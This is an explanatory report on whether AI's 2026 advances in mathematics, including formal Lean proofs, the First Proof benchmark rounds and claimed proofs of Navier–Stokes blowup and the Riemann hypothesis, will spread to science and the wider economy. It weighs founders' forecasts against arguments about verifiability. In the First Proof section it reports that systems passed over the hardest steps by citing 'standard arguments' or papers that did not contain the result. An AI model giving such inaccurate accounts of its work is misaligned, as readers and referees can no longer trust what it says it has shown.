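# Does automating mathematics lead to automating science and the economy? The arguments for and against

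## What AI has done in mathematics, and the question it raises

Computer programs have searched for mathematical proofs since the 1950s, but have succeeded mostly on short or very regular problems. In 2026 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to prove statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. People still did most scientific and economic work that year. Does automating mathematics lead to automating the other sciences, and then most of the economy?

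One answer is that automating mathematics does lead to automating science and the economy, because better mathematics lets scientists calculate what they now have to measure, skill in reasoning carries over to other subjects, and mathematical ability speeds up research on AI itself. Another is that AI succeeded early in mathematics because proofs are easy to check, and that most other work will be automated much later. A third is that empirical and causal fields need data about the world that proofs cannot supply.

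In this report, "chain" means the claim that automation spreads from mathematics to the other sciences and then to most economic work. The last step is broad automation, in which AI does most paid tasks across the economy. It would not count as broad automation if AI systems proved every theorem and wrote most software while people still did the nursing, building, driving and running of laboratories. Nor would it count if most workers consulted an AI system every day and then did the task themselves.

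### How a computer checks a proof

Consider a small theorem: the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook proves it in one line. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even. The reader fills in the rest, such as what "even" means and why the 2 can move in front of the bracket. A formal proof leaves nothing to fill in, because its author writes it in a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean, the language behind the best-known results of 2026, is both a programming language and a proof checker. In Lean the theorem and its proof can look like this:

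```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The part before "by" states that if m is twice some a and n is twice some b, then m + n is twice some c. The last three lines are the proof. They take a and b from the assumptions, give a + b as c, and use an automatic routine called omega for the remaining arithmetic. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program at its core, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written in Lean.

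The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Counted in lines, it is three for the theorem above. The extra length took people a lot of time. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn, quoted in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, estimated that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even with all the concepts already in the library. Larger projects split the work. For the prime number theorem, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend took single steps from a "blueprint", a map of the proof's statements and how they depend on one another.

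noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that people still have to confirm after a successful check. The author may have added an axiom, and so assumed something that needed proof. The file may contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without a proof. And the statement in the file may not be the one in its title. Suppose the conclusion of the theorem above were "m + n = c", without the 2. Lean would accept a proof, since every sum is equal to something, but the theorem would no longer concern even numbers. A person who knows the mathematics has to catch that kind of mistake.

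The same check can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the answer, with no human judgement. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of the even-number theorem and Lean accepts two. Accepted proofs get 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common form of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each reward. Each accepted proof then counts +0.75 and each rejected one −0.25, and the program shifts the model towards the accepted proofs and away from the rejected ones. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem, so trainers look for problems that a model solves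 some of the time. Where a problem has a single numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one instead of checking a formal proof, but this can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Three rounds of First Proof

Companies announce the problems their systems solve, but seldom the ones they fail to solve. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, gives a fairer sample. Its organisers collect ten problems that their colleagues encountered in their research and have already solved. Nobody has published the solutions, so they cannot be in a model's training data.

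| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the answers | Informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Best system, with cost | No official score | 7 of 10, $3,200 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |
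| OpenAI's public model on its own, with cost | No official score | 5 of 10, $117 | 7 of 10, $36 |

Press accounts of the February round disagree about the score because there was no official one. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round as an experiment in which the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded solutions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI, one of the participants, rated at least five of its internal model's ten proofs as very likely correct and withdrew a sixth after outside mathematicians had examined it. OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that the organisers had themselves tried some models that were publicly available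 at the time and found two of the ten proofs sound.

From June the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input after the start, and gave the referees anonymous solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues had also discarded problems that looked too easy after giving several leading models half an hour on each candidate. None of those models solved any of the ten problems chosen for the test. Even so, for seven of the ten, at least one system received a passing grade, which means that the referees found its solution essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions only. One system's approach to a problem about random partial differential equations differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees also noticed that the systems tended to work out routine steps in great detail but pass quickly over the hardest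 one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result.

First Proof (2026) reported that in October the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven on its own. Both scores were two higher than in June. (The June scores in the table follow from that comparison; Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best June system's score at six or seven.) ProofCouncil is a harness, which is software that breaks a problem into steps, calls one or more models many times and checks their work. It used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in everything it submitted. The writing was weaker than the mathematics. Referees found the citations adequate in only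 four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

Ten problems is a small sample, and the October set may have been easier than the June set. But scores rose and costs fell even though the limit on proof length went up. By October, then, public systems could solve most research problems that had an exact statement and a human proof of at most a dozen pages. The results are weaker evidence about problems that need a hundred-page solution or a new theory. For those, the evidence comes from individual cases.

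### Navier–Stokes and the October papers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The question is whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid, whose volume stays the same under any pressure, will always keep moving smoothly if it starts that way, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement gives four ways to win the prize, as the Hindustan Times explains in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Two require a proof that a blowup can happen, and both allow an outside force to push the fluid.

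On 8 September OpenAI announced a blowup of this forced kind, starting from a fluid at rest. About 10,000 AI agents, all running an internal model, had produced a written proof and a Lean version in 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, they used about a hundred years of machine time. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an Estonian commentary, put the cost at ten million dollars or more. By Port's account, a few mathematicians coordinated the work but contributed no expertise on its content. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Later that week, Clay first responded that the problem had "apparently been settled", with a review to follow at its own slow pace.

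Since the announcement, the result has faced questions about credit and verification. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, including drafts the pair had kept in one of OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denied it. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said that people had not yet verified the proof with the confidence they had in the Riemann proof. The Lean version is not enough by itself, because someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem on Clay's list and the argument in the paper.

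The version with no outside force also has a claimed solution. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted it in a 79-page paper on 20 November, but left out a file of numerical data that one key step requires. Nobody else can check the whole argument until they release the file.

On 6 October OpenAI published the same internal model's work on other open problems. The company counted 722 manuscripts, while the Indian newspaper Mint counted 719 papers on at least 372 problems. No field of research had received so many claimed solutions in one day. Specialists will need a good while to work out how many are both correct and important.

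### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. When the real part of s is greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other s except 1. It returns zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part exactly 1/2. If so, the primes stray from their average spacing as little as they possibly can. Many published theorems start by assuming the hypothesis, and a proof puts all of them on firm ground at once.

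Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's argument needs a technique from calculus that does not work for the whole numbers. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the decisive steps near the end and admits he has not yet mastered the parts it supplied. The proof is a different kind of evidence from First Proof, whose systems worked alone, because a specialist chose the approach and a model took it further than he could.

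He released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Several outlets also reported a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for that figure, calling it a joke. The proof's de Bruijn factor, the ratio of its formal length to its informal length, can't be calculated yet because nobody has written a human version.

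Checking the proof took one day. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, certified the statement and the proof. It helped that the library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this one. Separately written tools confirmed that Alpöge's conclusion matched the library's statement, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts. An independent rebuild then reproduced the exported proof byte for byte, and the main results were found to use only Lean's standard axioms.

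The remaining possibility was a fault in Lean itself, so the certifiers ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The certifiers also used an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Both organisations exist to promote Lean and its library, so they have good reason to welcome such a success, but anyone with the files can repeat the checks. For a result of this size, the logic has been scrutinised unusually thoroughly and quickly, but the ideas have received unusually little scrutiny.

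In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute treats the announcement of a formally verified proof as an event of "enormous historic significance", but expects reaching human understanding of the proof to be arduous. It stands by the principles of its prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize money.

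### Proof and understanding

All of these results answer questions that people had already asked. Riemann posed his in 1859, Clay fixed the wording of the fluid problem in 2000, and First Proof gives each system a finished statement. Automation has reached the part of mathematics that involves finding a proof of an exact statement. It is incomplete and not always cheap, but it now extends beyond problems that are easy for experts.

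Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving and invent the concepts that make proofs possible. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well an AI system can do it. So no test supports either the common claim that AI can solve problems but not pose them or the opposite claim.

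The sharpest protest came soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when Hugo Duminil-Copin of the University of Geneva and 27 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most distinguished prize in mathematics, published a statement that more than 8,000 researchers have since endorsed. They described a "severe misalignment of AI in mathematics" and warned of solutions divorced from human understanding. According to Mint, they argue that the search for an answer matters at least as much as the answer, because the tools people invent along the way often prove useful elsewhere. Imaginary numbers looked useless in the sixteenth century and now underlie electrical engineering. The medallists say OpenAI's papers have given them no surprising ideas or new lines of inquiry. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the fluid problem at CUNEF University in Madrid, called the 166-page proof "a bit of a Frankenstein"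 of existing research. Eugenia Cheng goes further. In a comparison repeated in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she says that flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is an achievement in helicopter technology and has nothing to do with mountaineering.

Mint itself replies that answers to long-standing questions benefit humanity whoever finds them, and that mathematicians have an interest in resisting disruption to their careers. It grants that the medallists' case rests on more than self-interest, but notes that researchers have already built on OpenAI's results in one or two cases, which is a small number, though it was still early. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. His forecast is compatible with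 the medallists' worry, which is about what people learn from proofs rather than who produces them.

How much this matters to the chain depends on who has to take the next step. A scientist can use a certified theorem without following its proof. Reusing the proof's method is harder, because someone has to find the idea in it and see where else it applies. Seventeen million lines of Lean are an obstacle if a person must do this, but may not be if another AI system can. Choosing the question looks like the more serious gap, since few problems outside mathematics come with an exact statement. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, nevertheless sees mathematics as a canary in the coal mine, an early sign of what is coming for science and for society as a whole, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. His view holds only if other fields share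 the conditions that let AI succeed in mathematics, and the three answers disagree about whether they do.

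## The view that solving mathematics opens the other sciences

People who expect mathematics to open the other sciences often don't distinguish between three reasons: that calculation can replace measurement (the computation link of the chain), that reasoning skill carries over to other fields (the transfer link), and that automating mathematics would speed up AI research (the AI-research link). Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false. A more modest view, that mathematics is only an early sign of what AI will do elsewhere, depends on none of them.

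### Known laws and unsolved equations

The idea that other sciences are limited by what can be computed is older than AI. In April 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists now knew all the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry". The only difficulty, he wrote, was that applying them exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble" (passage reproduced by the University of Rochester).

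A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound will capture carbon dioxide usually has to make some and measure it. If Dirac was right, she could in principle get the answer by solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons and nuclei behave. Students solve it on paper for a hydrogen atom, which has one electron. In anything with more electrons, the electrons repel one another, so they can't be treated one at a time. A table of the solution for the ten electrons of a water molecule would need 10^30 entries, even with only ten values per coordinate.

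Dirac therefore called for approximate methods that would explain complex atoms "without too much computation", and chemists have developed many since. An AI system that is good at mathematics might find better ones, and might also prove limits on their errors. Suppose a method calculates that the compound binds carbon dioxide with a strength of 50 units, and a theorem guarantees that the error is at most 2. If the chemist needs a strength above 40, she can skip the measurement. Without the theorem, she has to rely on the method's record with similar compounds or measure the strength in the laboratory.

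This is the best argument that proofs could replace some experiments, but it depends on useful guarantees existing, and an AI system might instead prove that no method is both fast and accurate. Scientists who know the laws governing a system also need to know what state it is in. Weather forecasters have good equations but still need current measurements, and a biologist who wants to simulate a cell has to find out what is in it.

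### The timetable in *Solve Everything*

In February 2026 Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and investor, published *Solve Everything*, a book-length essay that extends the idea to nearly every field. Wissner-Gross summarised it in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop. He thinks the world is short of expert attention and that AI will make it almost as cheap as electricity.

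He said on the podcast where the two launched the essay, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), that a field is solved when people can "just pour compute on" (computing power) and get solutions out. By that definition, mathematics is partly solved. In First Proof's October round, OpenAI's public model cost about five dollars per solved problem, and ProofCouncil solved two more problems for about fifty times the total cost. But human referees still had to judge the answers, whereas in the essay's imagined version of 2026, formal verification is already "a commodity service priced in cents per theorem".

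Diamandis and Wissner-Gross expect other fields to follow mathematics in the order below. This order combines information from Wissner-Gross's newsletter and a chapter summary by RDCO, a data company.

| Years | Fields | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Mathematics and code | AI checks proofs better than people can, and writes and debugs complex software |
| 2028–2031 | Chemistry, materials science, biology | Automated laboratories make and test what AI designs; a "virtual cell" simulates biology |
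| 2032–2035 | Energy, climate, food, infrastructure | Supplies become as dependable as a dial tone |

A timetable alone doesn't imply that progress in one field causes progress in the next, but RDCO says the essay also explicitly claims that solving mathematics leads to solving physics, then materials science, and then to fusion power. Wissner-Gross has been inconsistent about when physics is solved. In the newsletter he put it in 2026–2027 along with mathematics, while on the podcast he grouped it with chemistry and biology in the next phase. The earlier date leaves very little time for solved mathematics to lead to solved physics.

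The essay also gives a general, nine-layer method for turning a messy field into one that computing power can solve. In dermatology, one of Wissner-Gross's examples of a messy field, the first layer is deciding what patients are paying for, perhaps clear skin after six months. The second is listing the tasks that lead to it, from recognising a rash to choosing a cream. The third is data, such as photographs and follow-up visits. The fourth is a scored test that is hard to cheat and pays whoever passes it, which the essay calls a targeting system. The next two are an AI model and a means of acting on its answers, such as software that issues prescriptions. The last three are adversarial testing, rules and incentives, and distribution with maintenance.

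As people put these layers in place, the field moves through six levels. At L0, dermatologists disagree about what counts as success. At L1 they can measure it, at L2 they have standard procedures that give repeatable results, and at L3 AI handles about 80% of the routine work. At L4 customers pay for results instead of consultations, and at L5 only the supply of computing power limits the service. RDCO's central rule is to "automate the evaluation before you automate the work".

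This method does not require mathematics to come first. Dermatology would need its own data, its own test and its own means of treating patients even if every theorem had a proof. Mathematics comes early in the timetable because it already had most of the layers, including exact statements and a checker that is hard to fool, and needed no laboratory. The essay therefore gives two explanations of how automation spreads, with different implications for investment. The domino explanation, in which solving mathematics leads to solving physics, is a reason to fund more mathematics, while the nine-layer explanation is a reason to fund tests, data and laboratories in each field separately. Diamandis recommended the second approach to entrepreneurs on the podcast.

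Wissner-Gross's favourite example also fits the method better than it fits the dominoes. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted many millions of them. He says that a single one used to take a doctoral student five years or more. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and its designers did not need a new theorem to build it.

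Salim Ismail, a co-host of the podcast, objected that the six levels are only a taxonomy the authors have imposed on the past. He said industries get stuck, and gave autonomous driving as an example. Wissner-Gross granted that "it's only a model" but replied that field after field is giving way to automated intelligence. A few successes are also compatible with Ismail's view. To support a schedule that runs to 2035, the authors would need to show that fields have climbed the levels at a steady rate.

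They don't treat the schedule as certain, either. They describe two other futures, one in which institutions waste AI on advertising and grant paperwork and one in which a safety disaster halts progress. They think choices made within about 18 months will determine which of the three happens. Wissner-Gross has a commercial interest in the outcome, which he disclosed on the podcast. He is the founder and chief scientist of Physical Superintelligence, a company trying to solve physics in this way.

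### Mathematics as training in reasoning

Vlad Tenev, who also founded the share-trading company Robinhood, and Tudor Achim set up Harmonic to build what they call mathematical superintelligence. They explained why in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, an interview with two venture capitalists. Achim observes that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and he bets that the same will be true of AI. He expects such an AI to do excellent work in science and engineering but not, at least at first, to write the world's best history essays.

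Tenev offers himself as an example. He studied little except mathematics, left a doctoral programme at UCLA after a year, and later found programming and contracts easy to learn. He claims only an "intuition" that the same should be true of AI.

These observations about people are weak evidence. People who excel at mathematics may do well elsewhere because they were already fast learners, so mathematics may have taught them less than it seems. Interviewers also seek out the mathematicians whose companies succeeded. Achim adds that, in what he calls an open secret in the industry, training models on a lot of computer code makes them better at reasoning tests. He expects mathematics to help even more because it involves more general kinds of reasoning.

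The quantity of practice is a better argument for the transfer link. Harmonic can generate new problems without limit and check the answers with Lean, so a model could practise on far more proofs than there are patient records or chemical experiments to learn from. Achim points out that a system playing a board game against itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy and stops improving, whereas mathematics always has harder problems. If each proof teaches a model even a little about splitting a problem into cases or noticing a gap in an argument, the total could be large. Training experiments would have to measure how much carries over. One difficulty, which Achim mentions, is that Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a failed attempt was getting closer.

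Carina Hong, the founder of Axiom, makes the bolder claim that "math is AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hong gave her reasons in *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by Madrona, a venture firm that has invested in Axiom from the start. She expects AI to move from mathematics and code to physical engineering, then to everything else.

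Hong calls mathematics and code twins because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, a discovery in logic that a proof can also be a program. The theorem describes what the program has to return. For example, the Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even takes half of m and half of n and returns half of m + n. Proving that software behaves correctly is therefore the same kind of work as proving a theorem. A bank could state as a theorem that its payment system never pays a bill twice, then ask an AI system to prove it.

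Madrona reports that Axiom's system solved 98.93% of a software-verification benchmark on which leading alternatives solved 11 to 12%. It also reports that the system scored a perfect 120 on the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, in a year when the best human scored 110. Both figures come from an investor, and the software benchmark also uses the proof checker Lean, so they are poor evidence about fields that have no proof checker. Physical engineering is a harder step because an engineer could prove that a controller always keeps a machine within safe limits only for a model of the machine, and someone has to test whether the model is accurate.

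Hong also favors starting with mathematics because researchers can test ideas quickly, whereas those who use AI for physical experiments wait a long time for each result. Because mathematics has little training data, researchers also run into obstacles early and learn to get round them. This makes mathematics a good place to develop methods. That benefit is separate from the transfer link, because the researchers could apply what they learn to a model that had never seen a proof.

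Harmonic and Axiom both chose to teach mathematics directly, while many larger companies let mathematical ability emerge as they improved general models. So far there has been a good deal of transfer in the opposite direction, from general ability to mathematics. Hong says the team behind Google's general Gemini model took over the company's mathematical work after an early success with Lean. She also says that better general models help her formal prover, because they can draft an informal argument for it to complete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from work with Claude, a general-purpose model. Skills may well transfer both ways, but the founders' thesis depends on transfer from mathematics to other fields.

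Tenev did foresee the progress in mathematics. When forecasters gave a 43% chance that AI would solve, or significantly help solve, the next Millennium Prize problem, he thought that was too low. The Riemann proof suggests that he was right, but it doesn't show whether mathematical skill carries over to other sciences. The founders of Harmonic and Axiom, which both work on mathematical AI, have a strong reason to believe that it does, because their market would then be far larger than mathematics and software checking.

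### Faster AI research

AI research uses a lot of mathematics, so an AI system that is good at mathematics could help design better AI systems. Those systems would be better at AI research in turn, and after several rounds of improvement they could become capable of much more than mathematics. They would then automate the other sciences and most paid work, even if mathematics had not replaced experiments and skill at proofs had not transferred directly to other fields.

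### Mathematics as an early sign

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August 2026 about the future of his profession. He told The Washington Post that some AI companies had chosen mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence" (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*). He said that mathematicians may be "just the canaries in the coal mine" and that the same systems will go on to other fields.

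Mathematics could be automated first without causing the automation of science or the economy. Similarly, miners took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds first, but a canary's collapse did the miners no harm.

Suppose that a single quantity, general ability, rises with each generation of models, and that AI can do most research mathematics when this quantity reaches 10, most data analysis in biology at 15 and most office work at 20 (the numbers are invented). Suppose also that all three links fail: new theorems do not reduce the need for experiments, practice on proofs improves only proofs, and mathematical ability does not speed up AI research. General ability still rises, because companies build larger computers and train their models on more kinds of work, so AI still becomes able to do the biology after the mathematics. If every company had ignored mathematics, AI would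 have reached biology at the same time, but biologists would not have had its progress in mathematics as a warning.

This reading could also be wrong, because companies may have made their models good at mathematics by training them hard on problems with checkable answers, while general ability rose much less. Sutherland's explanation makes this more likely, since a company that treats mathematics as a proxy for intelligence has a reason to train for it specifically. Even if success in mathematics is an early sign, it doesn't show when later advances will come. In the example, reaching 10 doesn't show how long it will take to get from 15 to 20.

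In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. An advanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Patel now agrees that this did not transform the world. He writes in the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026) that he still sees mathematics as a concrete preview of AI progress in other fields.

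In that June conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked what it would mean if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Sanderson said it depends on the kind of proof. He described how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced, and Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model that knows both subjects could notice such a match, but Sanderson doesn't think this is the skill most office work requires.

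Fermat's Last Theorem was different because mathematicians had to build two large theories, of elliptic curves and of modular forms, before anyone could ask the question that connected them. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI system that could build theories like those affected only mathematics.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced less than five months later. From his description, it sounds more like connecting known ideas than building a new theory. But until someone has extracted those ideas from the Lean files, it is too early to use Sanderson's test to say what the proof implies for other work.

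### The premises of the chain

The full chain requires several claims besides the three links, and its supporters argue for some of them much more than for others.

1. AI systems can solve most mathematical problems that have an exact statement, and more computing power brings more solutions. Diamandis, Wissner-Gross, Tenev and Achim assert this, and Hong's plans for Axiom assume it.
2. Scientists know the laws of other fields well enough to calculate most of what they now measure. Dirac asserted that the laws were known for chemistry and much of physics. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross go as far as biology, where they expect the virtual cell to make the human body "a software problem", though they also plan for laboratories.
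3. An AI system that is good at proofs can find the methods that those calculations lack. The domino claim in *Solve Everything* assumes this.
4. Skill learned from mathematics carries over to other fields. Tenev and Achim assert it for science and engineering, and Hong asserts it more broadly.
5. Mathematical ability speeds up AI research enough to produce far more capable AI. This is an assumption for the founders discussed here. Hong attributes the self-reinforcing effect to coding, and the self-improvement that Harmonic describes is that of its own prover. Wissner-Gross believes that AI has begun to improve itself, but he presents AI research and the solving of other fields as competing uses of the same computers.
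6. Once AI does the reasoning in a science, it soon does the rest of the work, including the experiments. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross assert this on the condition that people build the automated laboratories. Hong assumes it when she moves on to "everything else".
7. Automated science leads to broad automation. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross come closest to asserting it, Hong assumes it, and Tenev and Achim's bet on science and engineering stops short of it.

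The argument needs premises 1, 6 and 7, and at least one of three routes: premises 2 and 3 together, premise 4, or premise 5. This makes it hard to refute by attacking a single route. If, for illustration, premise 1 is certain and each route has an independent 50% chance of working, the probability that at least one route works is 87.5%. But if premises 6 and 7 also each have an independent 50% chance of being true, the probability that the whole argument holds falls to about 22%. Premises 6 and 7, the steps from reasoning to laboratories and from science to the economy, matter at least as much as how mathematics helps.

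Sutherland's remark depends on the premise that AI succeeded in mathematics mainly through general ability, rather than through training that is possible only in fields with checkable answers. It does not depend on premises 2 to 5.

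## The view that mathematics will be automated long before most other work

AI may have succeeded in mathematics mainly because computers can check the answers. If so, mathematics is a poor guide to when AI will do jobs whose results are hard to check. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, argued that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s AI might be vastly better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse than people at most office jobs. Hilton is a former set theorist who works on the theory of AI safety at the research group ARC.

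He used "vastly better" to mean that an AI system could, within a couple of hours, formally prove or disprove any statement that a human mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. World output would meanwhile grow by less than 10% a year, though that could still be far above the usual rate of about 3%. He deliberately ignored the possibilities that AI speeds up AI research and that a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown stops progress everywhere.

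Hilton gave no probability, but in October 2025, traders in the prediction market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet* gave a similar outcome a 19% chance. A year after his post, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace, and that superhuman theorem proving was likely before the end of the decade. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he expects AI to be "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work very shortly. Hilton's forecast of a long delay before other work is automated is more disputed.

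### Cheap checks and free retries

Hilton starts from board games and video games, where a computer can easily check whether a player has won, and where researchers have needed relatively little effort to build AI that beats everyone. Success in mathematics is often easy to check too. One afternoon in July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials open since 1939. The result had been verified by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

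The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to produce them. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to a formal proof and to one of Wei's examples, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

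| Condition | Formal proof | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, if the formal statement is right | No, because other habits also affect health |
| Solutions can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, by measures of health |

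A proof fails only the last condition, and trainers can get round that by averaging passes and fails over many examples.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks (standard tests for AI) have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are too few of them to show that AI learns such tasks more slowly. A better reason to believe the law is that a model that gets a clear signal every few seconds can correct itself far more often than one that waits months.

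People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, such as by writing tests for a program. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem that a checker can mark only with the answer key. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so a model needs some other check to surpass human mathematicians.

An inexpensive check is most useful when failed attempts cost very little. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Lean identifies the correct proof, so nobody has to read the failures. At $10 an attempt, all 150 cost $1,500. OpenAI claimed a similar price, under $2,000 each, for solving ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade (Willison, 2026).

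Without a checker, someone would have to find the about three correct proofs among the 150 that the same model would produce. Even an excellent checker is of limited use without harmless retries. A surgeon can often tell whether an operation worked but can't perform it 150 times and keep the best result. A commenter on Hilton's post made this point, adding that harmless retries are common in mathematics and very rare in real-world uses.

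### Problems to practise on

To become better than every mathematician, a model has to practise on problems that nobody has solved, and a fixed collection of human solutions doesn't contain any. Hilton thinks two abilities and enough computing power would be sufficient to supply these problems.

One is writing new problems at every level of difficulty. Models learn most from problems they solve only some of the time, so the problems have to get harder in small steps. After a problem about the sum of two even numbers, a program might generate one about the sum of three, then one about the sum of any number of them. The program also has to stay close to mathematics that people care about, because a computer can produce true but pointless statements endlessly.

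The other is translating ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. According to a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), an AI agent called Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem by September of that year, but it worked from a human-written blueprint, which people refined when the agent struggled. Fourteen months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, so length is less of an obstacle than it was.

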